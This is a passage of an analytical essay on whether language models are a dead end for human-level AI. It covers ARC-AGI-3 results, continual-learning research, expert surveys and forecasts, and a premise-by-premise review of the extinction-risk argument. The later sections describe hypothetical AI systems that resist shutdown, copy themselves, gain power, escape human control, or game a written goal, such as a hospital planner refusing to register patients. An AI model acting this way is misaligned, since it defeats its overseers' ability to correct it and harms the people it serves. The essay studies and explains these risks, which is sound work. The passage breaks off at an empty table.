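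Chollet has objected that the intelligence in elaborate scaffolding is human, and that the model merely executes it. That was a fair criticism of some earlier results. With a harness people had built for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any game. It uses memory settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT, so 99.9% is a reasonable measure of the product, while 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies.

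People still cost less than Astra. ARC Prize paid testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost at least $170 per game. This is a minimum because the semi-private set used for its scores can contain at most 110 of the 135 games, as the other 25 are public. But Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

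### Whether passing the test refutes the limit

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in March, before Astra's results, Chollet said rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. After the results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had forecast and moved his predicted date for AGI closer, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The results refute the claim that a system built on a language model can't work out unfamiliar rules, but not his narrower claim about pretraining, since the models that passed had also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

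They also leave much of his definition untested. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes inside a game, but not how much it practised beforehand. If a laboratory had trained its model on thousands of similar games, it would look like a fast learner because it had done most of its learning earlier. This worry is realistic because in 2025 ARC Prize noticed a Gemini model using the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize also says that the games are closed-ended and predictable, unlike the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

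No ARC test requires a model to remember anything for long, and Astra's weights do not change as it plays the games.

### Context, notes and weights

Continual learning is the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill during use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. A language model could store what it learns in three places.

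The first is the context window, the text the model can read at one time, where models learn quickly. In an essay published by Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes writing with a model, passage by passage. The model's first four paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them it began to make good suggestions. By the next session, it had lost everything it had learned.

Written notes last longer, and a person can read and correct them, but they contain only what somebody managed to put into words. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement the two of them had made together because its summary left out the reason for it. Astra showed a similar loss when only its chosen notes were kept, scoring 36 points lower at maximum effort with the same weights and games. Some of that gap may exist because OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning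 preserved.

Changing the weights could store a skill itself instead of a description of it. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what the network knew before. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Let its output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let both weights be 1. It has correctly learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now train it on one new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model gets the new fact right, but it now answers 4 to the old question. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both correctly. Training didn't find them because nothing in the new example penalised the model for forgetting the old one.

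To limit forgetting, engineers can mix old examples into the new training data or restrict which weights may change. Most research on forgetting has used an easier task than learning a job. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) notes that the field has mainly taught models to recognise new categories without forgetting earlier ones, and that current methods often fail on other tasks.

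### Six months in a job

Patel's test of learning on the job is whether a video editor, after six months, understands what Patel likes and what works for his audience. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. If the editor reads, hears and writes 5,000 words an hour, the total is 5 million words, or nearly 7 million tokens, not counting video. A context window of a million tokens would hold about 15% of it. A 200-page file of notes would fit easily but would leave out 98% of the words.

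For many purposes the notes would be better than a person's memory. They would hold every password policy, sponsor's deadline and name that people keep misspelling, and a thousand copies of the model could use them on the same day. But suppose that in March the host rejects a clip because the joke needs too much explanation, and the model writes down "avoid clips that need explaining". In June there is a funny clip that a four-word caption could explain. The human editor, who has watched the host make a hundred such decisions, would probably keep it, but the model's rule is to reject it.

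It could do better by saving all hundred decisions as examples. This would probably work for clips, where an example is short and its outcome is clear. It would work less well for skills that combine thousands of small adjustments, like pacing an hour-long film. Patel compares this approach to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. In June 2025 he concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He also gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

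### Byrnes's argument about copying a learner

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, makes the more theoretical case with a thought experiment. A network learns an Atari game by trial and error, and its weights change as it improves over a million rounds. Engineers then train a transformer on a record of all the network's moves to predict the next one, freeze the transformer's weights, and let it play. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving beyond anything in the record, as the original network would have done.

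Byrnes thinks a transformer with frozen weights couldn't match a system that keeps learning by imitating it. The learning system improves because each change to its weights builds on earlier ones, and the transformer would have to reproduce millions of these changes in its temporary activity. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by discovering the learning algorithm and running it. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out. For the same reason, he says, a model can imitate a person as they are today, but not as they would be after years of building a new field.

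Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that learn how to learn in this way. Byrnes replies that the students only copied what their teachers had eventually discovered. He suggests testing this by cutting off the record before the teacher finishes improving and seeing whether the student overtakes the teacher.

The argument is mainly about imitation, and current models also go through RL. Byrnes believes that no adjustment to later training would give LLMs real continual learning, but he says he isn't arguing for this in the post. In the discussion below it, he offers a thought experiment that also applies to RL-trained models, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding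 matrices first, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it produces a token. It can write down what it has understood, but the same weights have to process that text afresh to produce the next token.

One commenter answers that the model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it could quickly pick up each new idea again. Reinforcement learning would reward explanations that worked. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about written reasoning supports the commenter in principle. Byrnes concedes that a model could emulate any computer step by step without understanding it, but he denies that real models would learn this way.

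Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. The nearest real test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a grammar book in its context window, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same book. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) then found in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar. Byrnes would expect roughly this result, although much better models have appeared since.

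### Retraining, and learning during use

A less elegant solution is to retrain often. In a reply to Patel's essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes laboratories that fine-tune their models every week, and later every day, on data from real jobs. No individual copy would learn as an employee does, but the next version would incorporate what all the copies had found. This suits common work such as programming better than one company's private habits, unless that company has its own version of the model. Byrnes also objects that a model trained on its own conclusions will eventually absorb a mistake and build on it. The risk is smaller where something outside the model, such as a failed test or a customer complaint, corrects the mistake first.

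Researchers have also tried to make learning during use work directly. The measured results are promising but small.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it had answered before. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with a LoRA adapter, and by 11% when training could change only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well each time. So an ordinary adapter may not be enough for lasting memory, but a more selective method might be.

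In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material about a passage and then train on that material. Without seeing the passage, the model then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But with repeated updates, it gradually forgot earlier passages.

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model. The model benefited from longer texts as much as one with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. The changes also last only for the text being read, so the method is more like a better context window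 than like six months of experience.

Google's Nested Learning, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues (2025), updates different parts of a network at different speeds. The fast parts absorb recent information while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. Its 1.3-billion-parameter test model, Hope, averaged about 57% on standard language and reasoning tests, against about 52% for a comparable transformer. Hope is a good small language model by that measure, but these tests don't measure whether it would learn a job.

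### How many examples a model needs

Even a model that could update its weights safely might learn too slowly to be useful. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but has a worse career than a more talented student who does well after 100. Chollet draws the same distinction. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was still a decade away. He complained, among other things, that RL reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would work out which steps had helped.

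A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about 150,000 times as many words. But the model has also learned law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, so the ratio exaggerates its inefficiency. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. On its language tests, most of which concern grammar, the first winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Models can therefore learn the structure of a language from about as much text as a child hears, though factual knowledge and problem-solving seem to need far more.

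There is better evidence that knowledge in the weights is less flexible than knowledge in the context window. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models invented facts, either in the context window or through extra training. Models given the facts in context were better at reversing a relation, for example getting from "A is B's parent" to "B is A's child", and at drawing simple conclusions. This complicates Byrnes's view that real understanding has to be in the weights. So does Astra's performance, since it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people without changing its weights. Current models learn quickly in context but slowly from training, and the unsolved problem is how to get what they learn in context into the weights.

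Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel, thinks the gap is a matter of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which RL could imitate if models judged their own work more reliably and learned more from each attempt. Laboratories can also make up for slow learning by training on many examples, since millions of copies can do a task once one model has learned it. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. Training on many examples helps much less where only a few exist, as in a single company's way of working or a new field of science.

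### Whether the missing part still has to be invented

Making a model larger doesn't make its weights change after training, so if human-level AI has to learn on the job, the weak claim is close to certain. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes only performance and cost, so a system with good notes and monthly retraining might meet it in many occupations.

The middle claim, that a major part is still uninvented, has less support. Researchers have already published methods for updating selected weights, having models write their own training material, and building networks that learn at several speeds. If one of these methods or a combination of them works at full scale, no major part was missing and the middle claim is false. But the experiments used models with a few billion parameters and fairly short tests, and forgetting remained a problem in some of them, so the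 middle claim is still open. The evidence doesn't support the strong claim, because an LLM that learned to update itself would still be an LLM. A six-month trial on one job would be more informative than another set of puzzles if it compared the model with a new employee and retested the model's old skills at the end.

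## What experts believe, and what the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large professional society, ran a survey that asked about scaling, not about language models. People who call language models a dead end often say that most experts agree with them, usually quoting the survey's figure of 76%. Few of them mention how many respondents answered the question.

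### What the 76% said

In March 2025, AAAI published the results of a survey of 475 people in a report by 24 senior researchers on 17 topics. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI 2025, p. 66).

This is the weak dead-end claim. It covers every current approach, including video models, game-playing systems and robot controllers as well as LLMs. Respondents could answer "very unlikely" whether they thought an LLM needed only one modest addition to reach human level or thought LLMs were worthless, so the figure doesn't show how many accept the middle or strong claim.

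Press coverage narrowed the question and overstated the answer. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models" and added the claim that most respondents believed companies had reached a dead end. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same substitution in its headline, although its text correctly refers to existing AI systems. Live Science also reported that some respondents cited the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later, as a sign of trouble.

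Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gave the result as 76% of 475 respondents, which would be 361 people. The true number is probably much lower, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. For some themes, the published percentages are precise enough to infer how many people answered. On AI agents, 68.86% and 54.49% match 115 and 91 people out of 167. On ethics and safety, 58.75% and 49.38% match 94 and 79 out of 160. About a third of the sample therefore answered each of those sets of questions.

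The number of people behind the 76% can't be worked out the same way, because a percentage rounded to a whole number fits too many totals. If between 31% and 55% of the sample answered the AGI questions, as with these other themes, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. Even with only 150 respondents, the margin of error would be about 7 points if they were a random sample. But they weren't, and people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that theme.

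AAAI's survey also included a question about symbolic techniques, which follow explicit rules of logic or probability. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This result is sometimes used to support the idea that LLMs lack something essential, but symbolic AI dates from the 1950s, so adding it to an LLM wouldn't require a new invention. It is also unclear what "half symbolic" means for a neural network paired with a symbolic checker, as in the Riemann proof.

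A smaller survey from October 2026 came closer to testing the middle claim. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what AGI would require. Of these, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is too small and too loosely defined to show what the field believes. The difference from 76% isn't evidence of a change of opinion, because the questions were different.

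Cybernews also asked when AGI would arrive, and 22.3% of respondents said it already existed, while another 43.7% expected it within five years. Added to the respondents who said AI needs a breakthrough, these groups come to more than the whole sample. At least 19 people must therefore have said that AI needs a breakthrough and also that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. So believing that AI needs a breakthrough doesn't rule out expecting human-level AI soon.

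### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%.

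The forecast year was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are almost 70 years apart. One possible reason is that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of obstacles.

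The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50% expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while those asked for the probability in particular years expected it in 34. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast since 2022.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all the progress since o1. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

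The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a smaller panel every month that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. The Institute uses the demanding definition of AGI described earlier.

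| Survey | Asked in | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third round | October 2023 | every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, third round | October 2023 | every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
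| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The dates in the last two rows make the forecasts look earlier than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. An expert who accepts both that figure and the 2050 date puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

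The Institute also asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%. The Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording after critics objected. Someone who expects the panel to split 23 to 77 should answer 23% whether they are 90% sure of that split or only 55% sure, so the answer doesn't show how likely anyone thinks rapid progress is.

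These surveys are a poor guide to the exact year, and AI researchers may be no better at predicting discoveries than other people. In 2023 the researchers expected all but six of 39 test tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann Hypothesis. The Riemann proof came three years after the survey, although a person chose its approach.

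The AI Impacts results nevertheless help to explain the 76%. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at AAAI's conference, among others, and ran its fourth round a few months before AAAI's report came out. If many researchers doubted that scaling would be enough but gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2042, they presumably expected somebody to invent what was missing. People who quote the 76% as a reason to stop worrying leave out that expectation.

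### Probabilities of extinction

In the fourth AI Impacts round, researchers gave an average probability of 18.3% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was higher than the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Portfolio reports that across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

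The extinction question also covers futures in which people survive but never regain control. Both this question and the ones about dates concern AI in general, so a respondent who expects the danger to come from something other than an LLM can still give a high figure. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that could do every task were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

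Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about the future of AI. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the sample was skewed by things like workplace or country, but they couldn't check whether respondents were more worried than non-respondents.

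Other surveys have produced much lower figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments. Superforecasters have a good record of predicting political events over a year or so, but no one has shown that they can predict extinction.

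People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When they had to give it as one in some number, with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People who pick a percentage rarely choose anything like 0.001%, so the AI Impacts figures may be too high. Those figures are weak evidence that the risk is close to 10%, though they are good evidence that many researchers take it seriously.

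Reports about "catastrophe" often concern something other than extinction. IDM describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a large enough cyberattack could cause such losses without threatening anyone's survival.

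### Where well-known researchers stand

The best-known participants in the debate hold more varied views than the phrase "LLM sceptic" suggests. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports what three of them said in Davos in January 2026. LeCun said LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI but that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

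The table gives a dated statement from each person and the dead-end claim closest to it. The classifications are approximate because none of these people was using these definitions.

| Person | Date | Position | Closest claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | January 2026 | human-level AI requires a completely different approach | strong | founder of AMI Labs, which develops world models |
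| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | systems that learn from experience will overtake LLMs | strong | joined Keen Technologies, an AGI start-up, in 2023 |
| Gary Marcus | March 2022 | neural networks need symbolic reasoning as well | weak | writes books and a newsletter criticising the industry |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | one or two more breakthroughs; 50% chance of AGI within the decade | middle | runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini |
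| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | models generalise far worse than people, and more scaling won't fix it | weak, probably middle | runs Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away, with several problems to solve first | weak | ran an AI education company at the time |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level research within two years | none | runs Anthropic, which makes Claude |
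| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of AGI by 2028 | none | co-founder of Google DeepMind |

Only LeCun and Sutton make the strong claim. Articles about doubts over LLMs, such as Kahn's, often mention Hassabis alongside LeCun, but his position is much closer to Amodei's. He expects AGI in five to ten years, and engineers might fill some of the gaps he lists, such as memory and continual learning, by adding to an LLM. His definition of AGI is also strict, requiring every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

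Legg's figure comes from a second-hand report in Inc. Russia, which reports that he raised it from 50% after a series of scientific results involving AI, including the Riemann proof. Some of the other results still lack independent confirmation. Legg has usually used "AGI" to mean a "minimal" AGI that can do the cognitive things people typically can, so he and Hassabis could both be right about the same system. His forecast also doesn't cover what kind of system it will be.

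Some of these statements can soon be tested. Amodei also said in Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. That year ends in a few weeks, and his prediction looks very unlikely to come true, since the leading models recently failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. LeCun's "never" has no deadline, so only a success for LLMs could settle it.

### Who gains from which answer

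Nearly everyone in the table has money or a reputation at stake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise AAAI's report, told Live Science that AI companies have invested too much in scaling to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down". The critics have similar incentives, since LeCun's company raised its money on the premise that LLMs won't be enough, and Safe Superintelligence needs investors to believe that new research matters more than having the largest data centre.

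Academics have a subtler interest in the answer. According to the safety chapter of AAAI's report, universities don't develop the leading models because of the models' scale and cost. If scaling is enough to reach human-level AI, most respondents to AAAI's survey can't take part in the most important work in their field. Their doubts may still be correct, but two-thirds of the respondents are academics, so they aren't a neutral panel, just as OpenAI's staff wouldn't be.

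Some critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of extinction to make their products seem powerful and to distract from the harm they already cause. The same chapter reports this suspicion but questions whether a company gains from the idea that its technology will end humanity. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It also describes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought its work could kill everyone, a resignation that is hard to explain as marketing.

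Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. Hassabis sells access to Gemini and still says that today's systems are nowhere near AGI. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. A slowdown could cost his company a lot of revenue, though it could also help the company if it is already ahead. LeCun's lack of worry is harder to assess this way. It suits a company that wants to build advanced AI, but he held the same view long before he founded one.

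### Doubts about LLMs and fear of extinction

If the extinction-risk argument depended on LLMs, people who doubt LLMs should generally be unworried. LeCun fits that pattern, but Russell doesn't. Russell thinks the gains from scaling since GPT-4 have been "incremental and expensive" and that current methods have fundamental limitations. He also chaired the safety chapter of AAAI's report with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. The chapter says that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue objectives that conflict with ours, and that we would be unable to stop them. It makes this argument without naming an architecture, and it quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing. It discusses LLMs separately, as a reason why questions about controlling AI have become more pressing.

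The report that produced the best-known figure against scaling also contains a warning about losing control of AI, so anyone who cites it to dismiss that warning is ignoring part of the report.

Views also differ among people who think LLMs lead to human-level AI. Amodei is worried, and so is Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A danger that close would almost certainly come from systems built on LLMs. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued with Peter Norvig in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023) that the leading language models already counted as AGI, had co-written *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* a few months earlier. That essay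 called extinction by AI very unlikely and a distraction from present harms. He may have changed his mind in the three years since.

| | Worried about extinction or permanent loss of control | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts that LLMs will lead to human-level AI** | Stuart Russell | Yann LeCun |
| **Thinks they will, or already have** | Dario Amodei | Blaise Agüera y Arcas |

One name in each cell shows that informed people hold all four combinations, but not how common each one is. The Cybernews survey gives a rough minimum for Russell's cell. In that survey, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and Playtech reports that 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least about 16 of the 103 researchers must therefore have given both answers. If the answers were unrelated,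 about a third of the sample gave both.

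## The extinction-risk argument, premise by premise

Russell can doubt LLMs and still fear extinction because the argument behind that fear starts from what an AI can do, whatever it is made of. It has six premises:

1. People will build AI that plans better than humans in many areas.
2. Some of it will act as an agent.
3. Its makers won't be able to set its goals reliably.
4. Most goals will give it reason to gain resources and resist correction.
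5. Once it has enough power, people won't be able to take control back.
6. The outcome will be human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes two ways goals can go wrong. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers wrote down, but they wrote down the wrong one. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it afterwards. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book retells their story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged that comes to prefer artificial chat partners to real people. Nobody can tell the difference while people are the only partners available, but Mink has no use for them once it can make its own.

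The premise about resources is known as instrumental convergence. If each option open to a system has an independent 1% chance of achieving its goal, the system has about a 10% chance of success with 10 options and a 63% chance with 100. This calculation is the same for any goal. Money, computers and freedom from supervision all add options, and being switched off removes them all. A system could therefore have reason to protect itself and gain power without valuing either for its own sake.

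### The argument before transformers

In a 1951 lecture, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing said that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". He pointed out that they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He didn't explain why their aims would differ from ours.

By 1960, programs that learned to play draughts had begun to beat their makers. That year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if people can't intervene quickly enough once a machine is running, they need to be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

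Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it would probably be built before 2000, and that mistake is a good reason to be wary of predicted dates in this field.

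The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out the premise about resources in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He claims in the abstract that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", and in the paper he lists neural networks, theorem provers, expert systems and genetic algorithms among those designs. In a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a machine that, for the sake of playing chess, would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself and try to steal resources.

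LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* recounts that Nick Bostrom later defended this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he combined it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He also considered routes to superintelligence that don't involve machine learning, such as copying a human brain into software. So all six premises were in print by 2014, three years before the first transformer.

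Later versions changed the presentation more than the substance. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell observed that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turned the argument into a chain of probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He explicitly placed no constraint on the algorithms a planner uses. He counted Google DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as planners already, but wasn't sure about a language model like GPT-3. A model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agent in his sense unless it uses plans to pursue an objective of its own.

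Yudkowsky and Soares meant *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a warning about superintelligence in general. They add on the book's website that LLMs are useful to study because they show how little anyone understands the minds that companies are creating. That remark is about the training method, which does matter to the argument.

### Replacing the transformer

Most of these writers didn't have LLMs in mind, but their argument could still depend on LLMs in a way they didn't notice. One way to check is to identify the property each premise relies on, then see whether the premise still holds if we replace the transformer with another design.

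The table covers two replacements. The first is LeCun's planner, which predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the plan that best meets its objective. This version leaves out the transformers that his team has used so far. The second is a hypothetical system whose goals engineers can easily read and edit.

| Premise | Property it depends on | LeCun's planner | System with readable, editable goals |
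|---|---|---|---|
| AI out-plans people | planning ability in many areas | holds if the design succeeds | holds if the design succeeds |
| Some of it acts as an agent | choosing actions for their predicted results | holds | holds if people use it to act |
| Nobody can reliably set its goals | training that shapes behaviour without revealing goals | holds for the parts it learns | mostly fails |
| Most goals favour gaining power | goals, plus an understanding of its own situation | holds | holds, but people may notice earlier |
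| People can't regain control | speed, ease of copying, skill at hacking and persuasion | holds | weaker, while people can still edit it |
| The outcome is disempowerment or extinction | what the system does with its power | holds | holds, but people have more chance to prevent it |

LeCun's planner fits the premise about agents better than an LLM does. He says he isn't worried about current systems partly because they can't really plan. His design is meant to plan, so if it works, that reason wouldn't apply to it.

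To seek power, however, a system needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness as well as the ability to plan. AlphaGo plans very well but lacks this awareness, because its model of the world covers only a Go board and can't represent the possibility that somebody might switch it off. A household robot that understood only kitchens might lack it too. A system with the broad understanding LeCun wants to build would probably have it.

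The premise about goals depends most on how the AI is designed. Carlsmith thinks goals are especially hard to control with methods like current machine learning, where developers search for a system that scores well on measured behaviour but don't directly control or understand its objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Their claim that everyone will die applies only to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). That condition covers Mamba, networks trained on video and agents that learn by trial and error, because each stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read. It wouldn't cover a system whose goal engineers could find and change.

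Even then, readable goals would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a hospital's planning system has the goal "keep the waiting list as short as possible". Anyone can read the goal, and nobody needs to worry that training produced a different one. But the system could shorten the list by refusing to register patients, and the hospital would have to anticipate that or catch it in time. Wiener's problem therefore remains even without misgeneralisation. Nielsen adds that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on the orders of a dictator or a doomsday cult. That argument is about misuse and doesn't need the premise about goals.

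The premise about control depends partly on software being easy to copy. An AI that could run only on one irreplaceable machine would be easier to contain, whatever its architecture. But none of the designs that critics propose in place of LLMs would be tied to a single machine.

So the argument depends on some technical properties of AI systems, above all broad planning ability and training that leaves their goals hidden, but not on whether they use attention, process text or predict the next word.

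### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what gaining or losing power would mean for those plans. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

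| Step, by 2070 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
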